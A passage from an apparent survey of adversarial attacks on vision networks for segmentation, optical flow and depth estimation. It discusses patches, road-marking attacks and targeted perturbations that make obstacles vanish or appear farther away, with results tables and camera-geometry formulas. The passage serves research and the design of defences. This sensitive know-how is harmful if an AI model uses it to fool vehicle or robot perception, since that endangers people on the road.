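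The researchers ran PGD for up to 100 iterations and stopped once 90% of the target pixels had the chosen label, so the highest possible success rate is about 90%. The test set had 150 images, each with vehicles covering at least 8% of its area. They then perturbed only pixels that were at least a set distance from any moving object. The table gives the share of target pixels that took the chosen label.

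| Network | How it gathers context | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | convolutions only | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | dilated convolutions | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | pooling at several scales | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

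FCN has the same ResNet encoder as DANet, PSPNet and PSANet. By the formula above, even an 18-layer ResNet has a theoretical receptive field 435 pixels wide, so pixels 100 pixels away are well inside it. The attack on FCN probably failed at that distance because those pixels had too little influence on the prediction. The other three networks add context modules to the encoder, which is the most likely reason attacks on them succeeded much more often.

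The table exaggerates the effect of distance because a larger minimum distance also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to perturb. The experiment does not separate these two effects. The results for individual networks also depend on the attack. In a version that measures the perturbation by its Euclidean length, success at a distance of 100 pixels fell to 23% on PSPNet but remained at 66% on PSANet.

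Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their figures support a narrower claim about context. DANet and FCN have almost the same mIoU on clean images (67% and 66%), yet an attack from 100 pixels away succeeded on 43% of DANet's target pixels and none of FCN's. DRN was also more vulnerable than FCN, although it is slightly less accurate.

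In all these attacks, more than 98% of the pixels outside the targets kept their labels. The error therefore appeared on the car without spreading across the area between the car and the perturbation, and the perturbed road kept its correct label. Someone who looked for the cause near the wrong pixels could miss it.

An attacker can also search for the most effective places to perturb. Nakka and Salzmann divided the static background into blocks and penalised every block with a non-zero perturbation, which drives the perturbation in most blocks to zero. They kept the blocks with the strongest perturbations and optimised those again. On Cityscapes, with 5% of the original background area, the success rate was 44% on PSANet, 21% on both PSPNet and DANet, and 1% on FCN. Their PASCAL VOC results for PSANet and FCN are identical to the Cityscapes figures. This looks like a copying error, so the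 VOC results don't reliably confirm the Cityscapes findings.

In a further test, they trained one perturbation to change as many labels as possible from a fixed region at the centre of the image, then applied it to 400 new images. When the region covered 1% of the image, the perturbation changed 37% of all labels on PSANet and between 2% and 4% on each of the other four networks. When the region covered 9%, it changed 90% of the labels on PSANet, 83% on PSPNet and 18% on FCN. PSPNet was nearly unaffected by the small region but very vulnerable to the large one, as might be expected if pooling dilutes a small change.

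### The dispute over optical flow

In optical flow, context appears to have the opposite effect. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, pasted a circular patch at the same position in both frames, so the true motion inside it was zero. They optimised the patch to reverse the direction of the flow that the network predicted without it. On KITTI, a patch covering 0.1% of the image raised FlowNetC's average endpoint error from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and one covering 4.8% raised it to 95.3 pixels.

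Almost all of this damage was outside the patch. In one test, the patch covered about 1% of the image and had been optimised on two other networks. FlowNetC's average error was 86.1 pixels over the whole image and 80.7 pixels outside the patch. Without the attack, it was 14.6 pixels by both measures. FlowNet2, which stacks several networks of this family, had an error of 34.2 pixels outside the patch, up from 11.9.

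The predictions of PWC-Net and two other networks hardly changed. Ranjan and colleagues attributed the difference to the networks' overall design. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoders, which shrink the image to a coarse grid of features and then enlarge the result. The three more robust networks use a spatial pyramid, which estimates the motion on a small version of the image and corrects it on larger ones.

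Their main evidence was the Zero-Flow test. They fed the networks two identical images of random noise, for which the correct flow is zero everywhere, and compared the internal features with and without a patch. In FlowNetC, the patch's effect covered the whole image by the end of the encoder, and the decoder then amplified it. PWC-Net predicted large motions at its coarse levels even without a patch, but mostly corrected them at the finer ones.

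Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, pointed to a counterexample. FlowNetS is also an encoder-decoder without a pyramid, and a patch of 2.1% of the image, in the worst position they found, raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels. For FlowNetC the increase was from 11.5 to 52.7. The main difference between the two networks is that FlowNetC has a correlation layer, which compares the features g₁ of the first frame with the features g₂ of the second:

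c(p, u) = g₁(p) · g₂(p + u)

For position p, a high value of c means that u is a likely motion. An ordinary texture produces one clear peak, but a repetitive pattern produces many similar peaks, which leaves the correct motion ambiguous. This is a form of the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in estimating motion through a small window. Schrodi and colleagues argue that adversarial patches contain such patterns, and that later layers spread the ambiguous signal to the surrounding area.

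To find where the attack takes effect, researchers ran FlowNetC with a patch of random noise and saved its internal features. They then ran it with an adversarial patch in the same place, substituting the saved features at one point in the network at a time. Without any substitution, the error was 26.0 pixels. Substituting the saved output of the correlation layer reduced it to 12.7, close to the network's normal level, while substituting the features that bypass this layer left it at 28.4. Replacing the encoder's features also stopped the attack, because the correlation layer takes its input from them.

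PWC-Net and RAFT also have correlation layers, so the layer alone cannot be the explanation. Schrodi and colleagues compared the networks' receptive fields before the first correlation. FlowNetC's is 31 pixels wide and can lie entirely inside a 102-pixel patch, while RAFT's is 106 pixels wide and always includes some of the real scene. To test the idea without optimisation, they drew a patch of regular stripes by hand. The table gives the average endpoint error in pixels for patches 102 pixels wide, each placed in the worst position for each image.

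| Network | Receptive field before correlation | No patch | Optimised patch | Striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 pixels | 11.5 | 52.7 | 46.1 |
| FlowNetS | no correlation layer | 14.3 | 17.4 | 20.1 |
| FlowNet2 | 31 pixels in its first stage | 10.1 | 12.4 | 21.6 |
| PWC-Net | 631 pixels | 12.6 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 106 pixels | 5.9 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

The stripes were nearly as harmful to FlowNetC as the optimised patch, which supports the explanation. A striped patch 25 pixels wide, narrower than the 31-pixel receptive field, barely affected FlowNetC in a typical position, with a median error of 11.7 pixels. But on FlowNetS, FlowNet2 and RAFT, the stripes did more damage than the optimised patch. The optimisation had therefore not found the strongest patch for these networks, and their worst-case error may be higher than either patch caused.

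Schrodi and colleagues then added convolutions to FlowNetC until its receptive field before the correlation was 103 pixels wide, and trained it with RAFT's procedure. The striped patch raised the new network's worst-case error only from 10.0 to 13.1 pixels. Better training could explain part of why the increase was so small, but in versions with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels, the worst-case error tended to fall as the receptive field grew. The exceptions were the two versions with 5 by 5 windows, which were less robust than the size of their receptive fields would suggest.

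They also tried to make RAFT vulnerable by giving it FlowNetC's narrow encoder, which alone raised its worst-case error under the striped patch from 8.7 to 10.5 pixels. Removing only RAFT's separate context encoder, which processes the first image independently of the matching, raised the error to 10.1 pixels. Making both changes raised it to 19.1 pixels. A narrow receptive field before matching therefore did limited harm as long as the network had another source of context.

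The evidence favours Schrodi and colleagues' explanation of the vulnerability. They also found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input colours differently from how the networks' developers did in training. With the correct scaling, FlowNet2's worst-case error under a patch of 2.1% fell from 27.6 to 12.4 pixels, while FlowNetC remained clearly vulnerable. The earlier finding about the decoder may still be correct, since Schrodi and colleagues accept that a decoder can amplify an error that begins in the correlation layer.

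The results for flow and segmentation are compatible because a wide receptive field lets distant perturbations affect a pixel's prediction, but also lets the network use more of the real scene, which can outweigh a misleading area. In the flow experiments, the error began with an ambiguous match inside the patch, and more of the scene helped to resolve the ambiguity. In the segmentation experiments, the attacker optimised the background to affect distant objects directly, and more context increased the background's influence. A wide receptive field does not protect flow networks against changes to the entire image. Schrodi and colleagues made flow networks predict arbitrary motion fields, including one in the shape of the number 42, using perturbations limited to 2% of the colour range.

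### From the patch to the whole object in depth estimation

Early patches against depth networks had mostly local effects, and their training objective is one reason. Yamanaka and colleagues optimised a patch so that the predicted depth within its own area approached a chosen value, either 3 or 150 metres:

minimise Σ_{i∈R} |D − f(x)ᵢ|

D is the chosen depth and R is the area the patch covers. The sum covers only pixels in R, so the optimisation gained nothing by changing predictions elsewhere. The patches worked well against the network with the VGG-16 encoder and less well against one with a larger encoder, DenseNet-161. On the larger network, a printed patch designed to make the network predict 150 metres had almost no effect near the bottom of the image, where that network tends to predict short distances, but worked better near the top. These experiments show that a patch can change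 the depth predicted for the area it covers, but they give little evidence of how far an attacker could deliberately spread the error.

*APARATE* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) extended the objective to the whole target object. Its loss covers every pixel in the object's bounding box, the rectangle that an object detector draws around it. The loss uses the squared difference between the predicted and desired disparities under the patch and the plain difference in the rest of the box, with disparities normalised to between 0 and 1. If the difference is 0.1, the squared term has a gradient of 0.2 and the plain term has a gradient of 1, so the optimisation concentrates on pixels outside the patch. Above a difference of 0.5, the squared term has the larger gradient, so the optimisation concentrates on pixels under the patch.

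They tested three models, Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth, all with a small convolutional ResNet18 encoder, on 100 KITTI scenes. For close objects, they counted a pixel in the box as affected if its disparity changed by more than 0.1, a tenth of the full range. On Monodepth2, the affected share was 99%, compared with 26% for the patch by Yamanaka and colleagues and 47% for a later one by Cheng and colleagues. For distant objects it was 87%, but the threshold was only 0.01, so smaller errors also counted.

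The conversion of these results to metres is unreliable. Guesmi and colleagues treat the average disparity change of 0.55 as a 55% increase in distance, so a car 20 metres away appears to be 31 metres away. But disparity is inversely related to depth, so the same change in disparity can correspond to very different changes in distance. If zero disparity represents an infinite distance, a fall of 0.55 from 0.8 to 0.25 makes the distance 3.2 times as large.

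A second patch from the same group was designed to look like an ordinary picture, such as a painting on an indoor wall. In *SAAM*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) report that a patch covering 5% of the image caused a depth error of 60% and affected 99% of the region. The model was DiverseDepth, a convolutional network, and the threshold was again 0.1. But both figures count only the pixels under the patch, so the 99% means that the patch changed the predicted depth across nearly all of its own area, which is not evidence of spread. The patch by Yamanaka and colleagues scores 98% by the same measure.

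*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) optimises the shape and position of the patch as well as its pattern. Its loss grows quadratically with the error under the patch and exponentially with the error on the rest of the car, so for errors of the same size, the gradient is always larger outside the patch. The paper reports an average depth error of about 18 metres, with over 98% of the car affected. In one example, the model estimated the car's distance as 6.8 metres without the patch, and the error with it was 19.2 metres, which would put the car at about 26 metres.

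The table shows the three sets of results side by side. Each column is a separate test, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Patch | APARATE test: share of the object's box affected | SAAM test: share of the patch's own area affected | Shape-varying test: share of the car affected | Shape-varying test: average depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanaka and colleagues | 26% | 98% | 44% | 1.5 m |
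| Cheng and colleagues | 47% | – | 83% | 7.2 m |
| APARATE | 99% | – | 96% | 16.7 m |
| SAAM | – | 99% | – | – |
| Shape-varying | – | – | 98% | 19.2 m |

The comparison by Zhao and colleagues puts the oldest patch at a disadvantage, because they took it unchanged from the published code but trained the patch by Cheng and colleagues themselves. Their tests of their own attack with one part removed are more informative. With only the loss for the area under the patch, the attack still affected 95% of the car, with an average error of 7.3 metres. With only the loss for the rest of the car, the error was 17.7 metres. An attacker does not have to aim beyond the patch for the error to spread, but doing so makes the error on the object much larger. The new shapes mattered less, since an ordinary rectangle, with no optimisation of shape or position, affected 98% of the car with an error of 16.5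 metres.

All these tests put the patch on the target itself, so they show errors spreading across one object rather than from one object to another. A patch on the road in front of a car would need its effect to spread from the road to the car. Zhao and colleagues state that they wanted to change only the car's depth, but neither their depth loss nor APARATE's penalises changes outside the target. An error confined to the car could therefore get the same score as one that also distorts the road.

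These results come mainly from convolutional networks and don't transfer directly to current models with transformer encoders. The SAAM experiments included two such models, GLPDepth and MIMDepth. In an untargeted attack with a patch covering 5% of the image, their errors were 49% and 47%, compared with 62% for DiverseDepth and 59% for Monodepth2. This suggests that they resist the attack somewhat better within the patch, but the score again excludes every pixel outside it.

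Robot-arm recordings by Jiang and colleagues provide evidence of long-range influence in current transformer models, though the recordings did not involve an attack. Objects on a table changed the estimated scale of the background, and at least eight of the models that showed this effect have transformer encoders. The objects improved the estimate, but the same connections could carry a harmful change. To determine how large an error an attacker could cause this way, researchers would need to measure the average error outside the patch, using one scale for both the clean and attacked maps.

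## Errors that leave the scene plausible

Two depth maps can contain the same amount of error but differ in how easy it is to notice. Suppose a flat wall is 10 metres from the camera. In one map, each pixel is randomly 1 metre too near or too far, so the wall appears covered in spikes. In the other, every pixel is 1 metre too far, so the wall still appears flat, but at 11 metres. The mean absolute error is 1 metre in both maps. Error is scattered when neighbouring pixels are wrong in unrelated ways, as in the first map, and structured when the wrong values together describe a different scene, as in the second.

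A simple smoothness check averages the depth differences between neighbouring pixels. On the spiky wall, neighbours have opposite errors half the time, so the average difference is 1 metre. On the shifted wall it is zero, as in the true map. Some structured errors even make the false map smoother than the true one. If a car at 20 metres stands in front of a background at 60 metres, a row of pixels that crosses the car has two jumps of 40 metres. An attack that replaces the car's depth with the background's removes both jumps.

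A stronger check would compare the map with many depth maps of ordinary scenes. It would reject the spikes and perhaps a car floating above the road, but it couldn't reject an empty street, because many real streets are empty. To detect a missing car, a system has to compare the depth map with another source, such as the image or a second camera. Defences based on consistency checks work this way.

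An untargeted attack isn't designed to keep the depth map believable, but its errors aren't necessarily scattered. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest untargeted attack raised one network's RMSE from 4.2 to 42.3 metres. That figure alone doesn't show whether the attacked maps still looked like streets.

### Choosing a false scene

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, tested how far an attacker can choose the false scene. For an image x and a target depth map t, they looked for a perturbation δ that solves

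minimise Σᵢ |f(x + δ)ᵢ − tᵢ| / tᵢ subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

Dividing by tᵢ gives a 1-metre error at 10 metres the same weight as a 5-metre error at 50 metres. The optimisation takes 500 gradient steps. An adapted version of DAG, the segmentation attack, pushes the prediction away from the original as well as towards the target. In segmentation the two goals are compatible, because lowering the probability of one class raises the others. A depth value can move away from the original without limit, so DAG overshot the target and had larger errors.

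Most of the tests used Monodepth2, a convolutional successor to MonoDepth, on 200 driving images from KITTI. The four budgets were 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.5 to 5 steps on the 255-step scale. At the largest budget, 28 people compared 40 pairs of images, 20 of which contained a perturbed image, and each person spotted one on average.

Rescaling the whole scene was the easiest task. The target was the network's own prediction multiplied by a constant, and error was measured as the average relative difference from that target. With a target 10% closer, an attack that did nothing would have an error of 11%. At the smallest budget, the error was about 3% for targets 10% closer or farther, so the attack achieved roughly 70% of the intended change. At the largest budget, the error was below 0.5% for changes of 10%, about 1% for changes of 30%, and below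 2% for changes of 45%, although the results for 45% varied much more. Median scaling would hide all these changes from an evaluator.

Wong and colleagues needed about twice as much total perturbation to make the network predict a mirror image of the scene as they did for a 10% rescaling. In another attack, the target was the network's prediction for a different street. In their examples, cars disappeared, walls and trees appeared beside open streets, and a busy urban street became an empty road. Such a target is the network's output for a real photograph, so no check that examines only the depth map could reject an exact copy of it. The examples do not show how exact the copies usually are.

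Turning the predicted scene upside down mostly failed. Even at the largest budget the error was about 15%, and parts of the cars and road stayed at the bottom of the map. When the researchers turned an unperturbed photograph upside down, Monodepth2 still predicted near surfaces in the lower half, which now showed the sky. With an indoor model, trained on rooms with more varied layouts, turning the predicted scene upside down was easier than mirroring it. What a network has learned about ordinary scenes therefore seems to make it resist bizarre targets more than believable ones. This resistance has limits, since another perturbation moved a single vehicle up by about 42% of the image, leaving it in mid-air.

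### Moving or removing one object

Changing one part of the depth map while preserving the rest was harder than rescaling the whole map. When the target moved one class of object 10% closer or farther, the prediction differed from the target by about 1% for vehicles and vegetation but about 6% for people and traffic signs. If these errors cover only the pixels of that class, the attack on people achieved less than half of the intended change.

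To remove a single object, Wong and colleagues filled its outline in the target map with depths interpolated from around its edge. In their examples, pedestrians and cyclists disappeared and the road ahead looked clear. Most of the perturbation was on the object, but some was in the surroundings. When they allowed changes only on the object, some objects disappeared completely and others only partly. When they allowed changes everywhere except on the object, parts of it still disappeared. This matches Nakka and Salzmann's indirect attacks on segmentation, although the evidence here is a few pictures.

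The change from the true scene to a false one can also be gradual. In experiments, applying a quarter, half or three-quarters of a perturbation that mirrors the scene moved parts of the predicted scene smoothly towards their mirrored positions. An attacker could therefore weaken a perturbation to get a milder version of the same false scene.

Zhang and colleagues tried to move objects much farther, with a budget of 16/255, about three times the largest budget in the other study. They selected cars, people and riders less than 50 metres away and set the target distance to 100 metres. The table gives the average estimated distance of these objects for four networks that differ in their encoder.

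| Encoder | Before the attack | After the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.8 m | 72.4 m | 3.5 |
| VGG-16 | 20.6 m | 76.5 m | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8 m | 79.8 m | 3.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 21.3 m | 56.7 m | 2.7 |

The attacks reportedly move objects to three or four times their true distance, for example from 20 to 80 metres. That holds for three of the four networks, and the starting distance is the network's own estimate rather than a measurement. In one image, the attacks changed a car's estimated depth from 11.4 metres to values between 4.4 and 80.8 metres, while a nearby pole kept its depth. The averages include only the target objects, so they don't show how much the rest of the depth map changed.

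A car moved in this way is less believable than a missing one. Its outline in the image stays the same, so if its estimated distance rises from 20 to 80 metres, its estimated height and width quadruple. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, its wheels end up 6 metres below the camera, or 4.5 metres under the road. Software that checks the size of cars or their position relative to the road could detect this error, but those checks would not flag an empty lane.

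### Limits on transfer

Both studies found that perturbations designed to produce a chosen false scene rarely transfer to another network. Those that Wong and colleagues computed for Monodepth or Monodepth2 did not work on PackNet, which has a different design, and those for PackNet did not work on the other two. Between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which have similar designs, transfer weakened as the budget grew, perhaps because larger perturbations fit one network too closely. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best transfer raised another network's estimate from 21 to 36 metres, while the other combinations with the same attack method reached only 23 to 27 metres. Untargeted perturbations transferred better, raising the RMSE to between 1.8 and 4 times its normal level. Causing some large error seems to require less knowledge of the network than causing a particular one.

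Wong and colleagues concluded that their perturbations could not cause harm outside research, because the perturbations did not transfer between networks and took about 12 seconds per image to compute. But one perturbation they optimised for both Monodepth and Monodepth2 worked on each as well as a perturbation made for that network alone. An attacker with a list of likely models could therefore optimise one perturbation for those models, without relying on transfer. A fixed patch avoids the need to compute a perturbation for each image, since the attacker can compute the patch in advance.

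These experiments date from 2020 and used convolutional networks, most of them trained on driving images. The later studies discussed below include transformer and diffusion models but test patches and ordinary pictures. The evidence that an attacker can replace an entire scene with a chosen one still comes from the older networks.

### The cues behind a believable error

A small change can move a whole surface coherently if the network infers many distances from one cue. For example, if a network places the horizon 6 pixels too low, every point where an object touches the road appears closer to the horizon and therefore farther away. With the focal length and camera height used earlier, a car at 10 metres moves to 10.6 metres, one at 30 metres moves to 36, and one at 60 metres moves to 90. The road is still a flat plane in the false map, but it slopes downwards by 6/720, which is less than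 1%.

Van Dijk and de Croon found errors of this kind in MonoDepth on ordinary images. They compared the true horizon in nearly 1,900 KITTI images with the horizon implied by the predicted road surface. On average, the predicted horizon moved only 0.6 pixels for each pixel the true horizon moved. When they cropped images at different heights to imitate larger camera tilts, the figure was 0.71, and the estimated distances to obstacles also changed. At a rate of 0.6, a 15-pixel horizon shift would produce the 6-pixel error in the example.

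The point where an object touches the ground determines where the network places it. Erasing the middle of a car hardly changed the depth map. When only the bottom and side edges were left, MonoDepth still predicted an almost complete car, but without the bottom edge it predicted two thin objects. MonoDepth missed a fridge and a dog pasted onto the road but detected both when they had a dark shadow underneath, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its doors. It also detected triangles, whether black or covered in car texture, and their predicted distances seemed to depend on their lowest points.

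The network thus appears to fill in a whole object from a few edges. This could explain how a perturbation can make an object disappear without leaving a ragged hole in the map. It also fits with what Wong and colleagues observed, that perturbations for rescaling a scene were concentrated at object boundaries and on the road. But nobody combined the two experiments, so they don't prove that the perturbations work through these edges.

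Texture also matters, but colour hardly does. Converting the images to greyscale raised MonoDepth's absolute relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130. Replacing each object with the average colour of its class, which removes all texture, raised it to 0.244.

In the final version of their paper, van Dijk and de Croon tested four networks, including MonoDepth, and found that none of them used an object's apparent size to estimate its distance. Apparent size could in principle rule out some false distances, since a car that looks large in the image cannot be far away. Without this cue, a network can more easily be made to predict a distance at which the car would have to be four times its real size. This may explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, but the networks they attacked weren't among the four tested.

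### A patch on the road

If networks use the road to judge distance, an attacker may not need to touch the obstacle. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Road Markings*, tested eight depth models for this reliance on the road, five of them with vision transformers. For each input pixel, they computed how strongly a small change would alter the average depth predicted for an obstacle, which amounts to averaging the Jacobian's rows over the obstacle's pixels. In all eight models, the road near the obstacle had a strong influence.

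They then optimised patches that look like ordinary road markings and inserted them into 100 KITTI scenes, between the camera and a car, pedestrian or roadblock about 12 metres away. Each patch was as wide as the lane and about 4.5 metres long. The optimisation increased the obstacle's predicted depth. It gave extra weight to pixels whose depth had changed less than average, because uneven depths within one obstacle would look suspicious. It also penalised changes in the predicted depth of the patched road, so they were explicitly seeking a structured error.

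The table gives the relative increase in the obstacle's predicted depth, averaged over the three obstacle types, and the share of its pixels where the predicted depth rose by more than 14%.

| Model | Encoder | Relative increase | Affected share of obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthHints | convolutional | 1.12 | 94% |
| Monodepth2 | convolutional | 2.49 | 98% |
| ManyDepth | convolutional | 0.92 | 94% |
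| MiDaS | transformer | 0.31 | 83% |
| AdaBins | transformer | 1.83 | 99.9% |
| GLPDepth | transformer | 0.40 | 84% |
| Depth Anything | transformer | 0.50 | 97% |
| DPT with DINOv2 | transformer | 4.49 | 99.9% |

From the average increase of 1.507, Liu and colleagues conclude that an obstacle at 12 metres would appear at 30 metres. The average depends heavily on the result for DPT. The median increase of about 1.0 would make the obstacle appear at 24 metres, and the increase for MiDaS would make it appear at 16 metres. All these conversions are uncertain because the models output relative depths, and an unknown added constant would change the proportional increases.

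The comparison of patch positions is stronger evidence that the road matters. On Monodepth2, a patch on the road increased a car's predicted depth by 1.87 times its original value, while patches of similar size above the car and to its right increased it by 0.41 and 0.29 times. The difference was even larger for pedestrians and roadblocks. The comparison used only one model.

The researchers attribute the effect to perspective. Lane edges converge towards the vanishing point, and a lane of constant width provides a reference for scale at every distance. The effect could also come from the contact point, because the patches began exactly at the obstacle's lower edge. When the researchers left a gap of up to 20 pixels between patch and obstacle, the effect weakened on MiDaS and Depth Anything but remained strong on GLPDepth. The weakening is consistent with either explanation.

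A patch can also affect obstacles it was not optimised for. On Monodepth2, a patch optimised with images of cars increased the predicted depth of pedestrians by 1.9 times its original value, but on GLPDepth, a patch optimised with pedestrians had no effect on roadblocks. A printed patch also increased Monodepth2's predicted depth, by an average of 1.09, in a model street at a scale of about 1:50. The researchers did not test it on a real road.

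Like the digital perturbations, the patches required full access to the model. On models the attacker had not used in the optimisation, the average change was between −0.07 and 0.01, and three techniques for improving transfer made almost no difference. Neither the optimisation nor the scores covered the scene beyond the obstacle and the patch, so it is unclear how believable the complete maps were. If the obstacle's predicted depth changes from 12 to 30 metres while the road's stays correct, the map has an 18-metre jump where the obstacle touches the road.

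### False relief in ordinary pictures

Believable errors also occur on images that nobody has optimised against a model. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of pavement art, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on flat or gently curved surfaces. They marked each illusion by hand, excluding any real objects in front of it, and took four crops from each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each. Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro, Marigold, DepthFM, ZoeDepth and MiDaS all predicted relief that did not exist.

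Removing the surroundings could cause the same failure. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly predicted a flat road from the full image, but predicted obstacles when given only a crop of a patterned section of that road. The pattern was the same in both images, so the surrounding scene must have helped the model interpret it.

Nguyen and colleagues measure the false relief with second differences. For three neighbouring depths, the second difference is d₁ − 2d₂ + d₃, which is 0 for 10, 10 and 10 metres and 2 for 10, 9 and 10 metres. This smoothness check can detect a structured error here because the annotators already know that the surface is smooth. Without that knowledge, they could not rule out that the bump was a real kerb.

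In a control experiment, an image with an illusion scored about 861, while an edited version without the illusion scored about 54. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 on the benchmark and its predecessor scored 495, so the newer model did worse by this measure. The score is calculated after rescaling the depths in each marked region to a common range, so it doesn't measure the height of the false relief. A bump of 2 centimetres on a flat wall can score as high as one of 2 metres.

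Like a targeted attack, these failures produce a coherent false surface, and nothing in the depth map shows that it is false. They probably also rely on some of the same cues, since pavement artists use shading and converging lines to suggest depth. The cause is very different, because the artists designed their pictures to deceive people and had no access to a depth model. They worked without a perturbation budget or a target depth map, and they made no hidden changes. All six families of models failed on these pictures, whereas targeted perturbations and road patches rarely worked on a second model, so someone who wanted to exploit such illusions might not need access to the model.

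The difference also affects how easily the error can be detected. When a perturbation deletes a car from the depth map, the car is still visible in the image, and a separate object detector may find it. When a painting of a hole produces a hole in the depth map, the image also shows a hole, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

A second viewpoint can resolve this, because paint on a flat road shifts between two cameras exactly as the road does. Nguyen and colleagues report that RAFT-Stereo, a network that matches points between two images, had an average disparity error of 1.6 pixels on illusions from an earlier dataset. The error was 5.8 pixels for Depth Anything V2, and 4.4 for Depth Pro even after its scale and shift were corrected. DUSt3R and VGGT also accept several images, but their errors were 6.7 and 6.2 pixels, so additional views evidently do not help every model that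 can use them.

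## From an error in the image to an error in metres

Cars and robots plan their movements in metres, so the danger of an attack depends on how an error in the image translates into an error in metres. RAFT-Stereo's average error on painted illusions is 1.6 pixels. With cameras like those on the KITTI car, that would be an error of about 4 centimetres for a surface 3 metres away, but tens of metres for one 80 metres away.

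### Back-projection

Let X be a point's distance to the right of the camera's axis, Y its distance below the axis and Z its depth. A pinhole camera with focal length f shows this point u = fX/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and v = fY/Z pixels below it. Solving for X and Y gives the back-projected point:

P = (uZ/f, vZ/f, Z) = Z · (u/f, v/f, 1)

The last bracket depends only on the pixel and gives the direction of its viewing ray. If the depth is wrong by e, the point moves along that ray by e · (u/f, v/f, 1).

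With a focal length of 720 pixels, a pixel 360 pixels to the right of the centre has the ray (0.5, 0, 1). If its depth is 6 metres too large, the point also moves 3 metres to the right. A parked car 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to the right would appear 26 metres ahead and 13 metres to the right. If the depth is 6 metres too small, the car would appear 14 metres ahead and 7 metres to the right, about a lane's width closer to the vehicle's path. At the image centre, the same depth error causes no sideways shift.

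The misplaced point still projects to its original pixel, so projecting the 3D scene back into the same camera can't reveal the error.

The same formula shows which errors keep flat surfaces flat. Substituting P into the equation of a plane, aX + bY + cZ = k, gives

1/Z = (au + bv + cf) / (kf)

Inverse depth changes linearly across the image of a flat surface. Multiplying every depth by a constant keeps this change linear, so the surface stays flat. Adding a constant to every inverse depth also keeps surfaces flat, but it tilts most of them. Adding a constant to the depth itself bends those surfaces. If a camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, adding 2 metres to every depth puts the road 30 centimetres too low at a true distance of 10 metres but only 7.5 centimetres too low at 40 metres, so the road appears to dip in front of the vehicle.

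### False surfaces at object edges

Suppose again that a car at 20 metres stands in front of a background at 60 metres. Pixels on the car's outline may cover parts of both, and networks often give them a depth in between. A pixel with a predicted depth of 40 metres back-projects to a point in empty air. Neighbouring pixels at 30, 40 and 50 metres form a thin sheet that stretches from the car towards the background. Each pixel adds about 5 centimetres to the sheet's width, but the sheet can be up to 40 metres long.

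Training can encourage this mistake. If an edge pixel is equally likely to belong to the car or the background, a prediction of 40 metres minimises the expected squared error, even though no surface is there.

An attack that shifts the outline by a few pixels has a similar effect. If the outline moves outwards by 3 pixels, the predicted depth of a strip of background drops from 60 to 20 metres, which creates a false surface about 8 centimetres wide. Each point on that surface is wrong by 40 metres, but the average error over the image would hardly change.

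### Depth from two cameras

Place a second camera a distance B to the right of the first, facing the same way. B is the baseline. The point at (X, Y, Z) appears at fX/Z in the left image and at f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The difference is the disparity d = fB/Z, so

Z = fB/d

Differentiating gives the size of the depth error per pixel of disparity error:

|dZ/dd| = fB/d² = Z²/(fB)

The same small disparity error causes four times the depth error at twice the distance. The table assumes a focal length of 720 pixels and a baseline of 0.54 metres, roughly those of the KITTI cameras.

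| True distance | Disparity | Z²/(fB) | Disparity one pixel too small | Disparity one pixel too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38.9 pixels | 0.26 m | 0.26 m too far | 0.25 m too near |
| 40 m | 9.7 pixels | 4.1 m | 4.6 m too far | 3.7 m too near |
| 80 m | 4.9 pixels | 16.5 m | 20.7 m too far | 13.7 m too near |

The formula is exact only for very small errors. For larger ones, underestimating the disparity changes the depth more than overestimating it by the same amount, and it makes an obstacle seem farther away. At 80 metres, underestimating the disparity by 4.9 pixels is enough to move a surface to infinity. A shorter baseline increases the depth error per pixel, so a small robot with cameras 5 centimetres apart would have about 11 times the error.

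D1, the usual score for stereo, does not show this dependence on distance. Under KITTI's outlier rule, it counts a disparity as wrong only if the error exceeds both 3 pixels and 5% of the true disparity. With the cameras in the table, a disparity 3 pixels too small adds 0.8 metres to the estimated distance of a surface at 10 metres, and 18 metres at 40 metres. At 80 metres, a disparity 2.9 pixels too small counts as correct, although it puts the surface at 198 metres.

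In a monocular model, the depth error depends on what the network has learned and what the attacker wants, so no fixed law of this kind applies. If the model relied only on the point where an object touches a flat road, the earlier formula Z = fY/y would give a depth sensitivity of Z²/(fY), with the camera height Y in place of the baseline. But some attacks make the whole predicted scene 10% larger, so the error grows in proportion to distance. Others move one car to four times its distance and leave the rest of the scene in place.

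The stereo law also doesn't limit the disparity error itself. With the cameras in the table, a network that considers disparities from 0 to 192 pixels can return any depth from 2 metres to infinity.

### How a stereo network finds a match

A second camera makes attacks harder but does not prevent them, because disparity depends on finding the same point in both images. For a pixel x in the left image, the candidates lie on the same row of the right image, at x − d for each possible disparity d. The matching cost C(x, d) measures how different the two positions look. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, describe four stages in most current networks:

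1. Extract features from both images.
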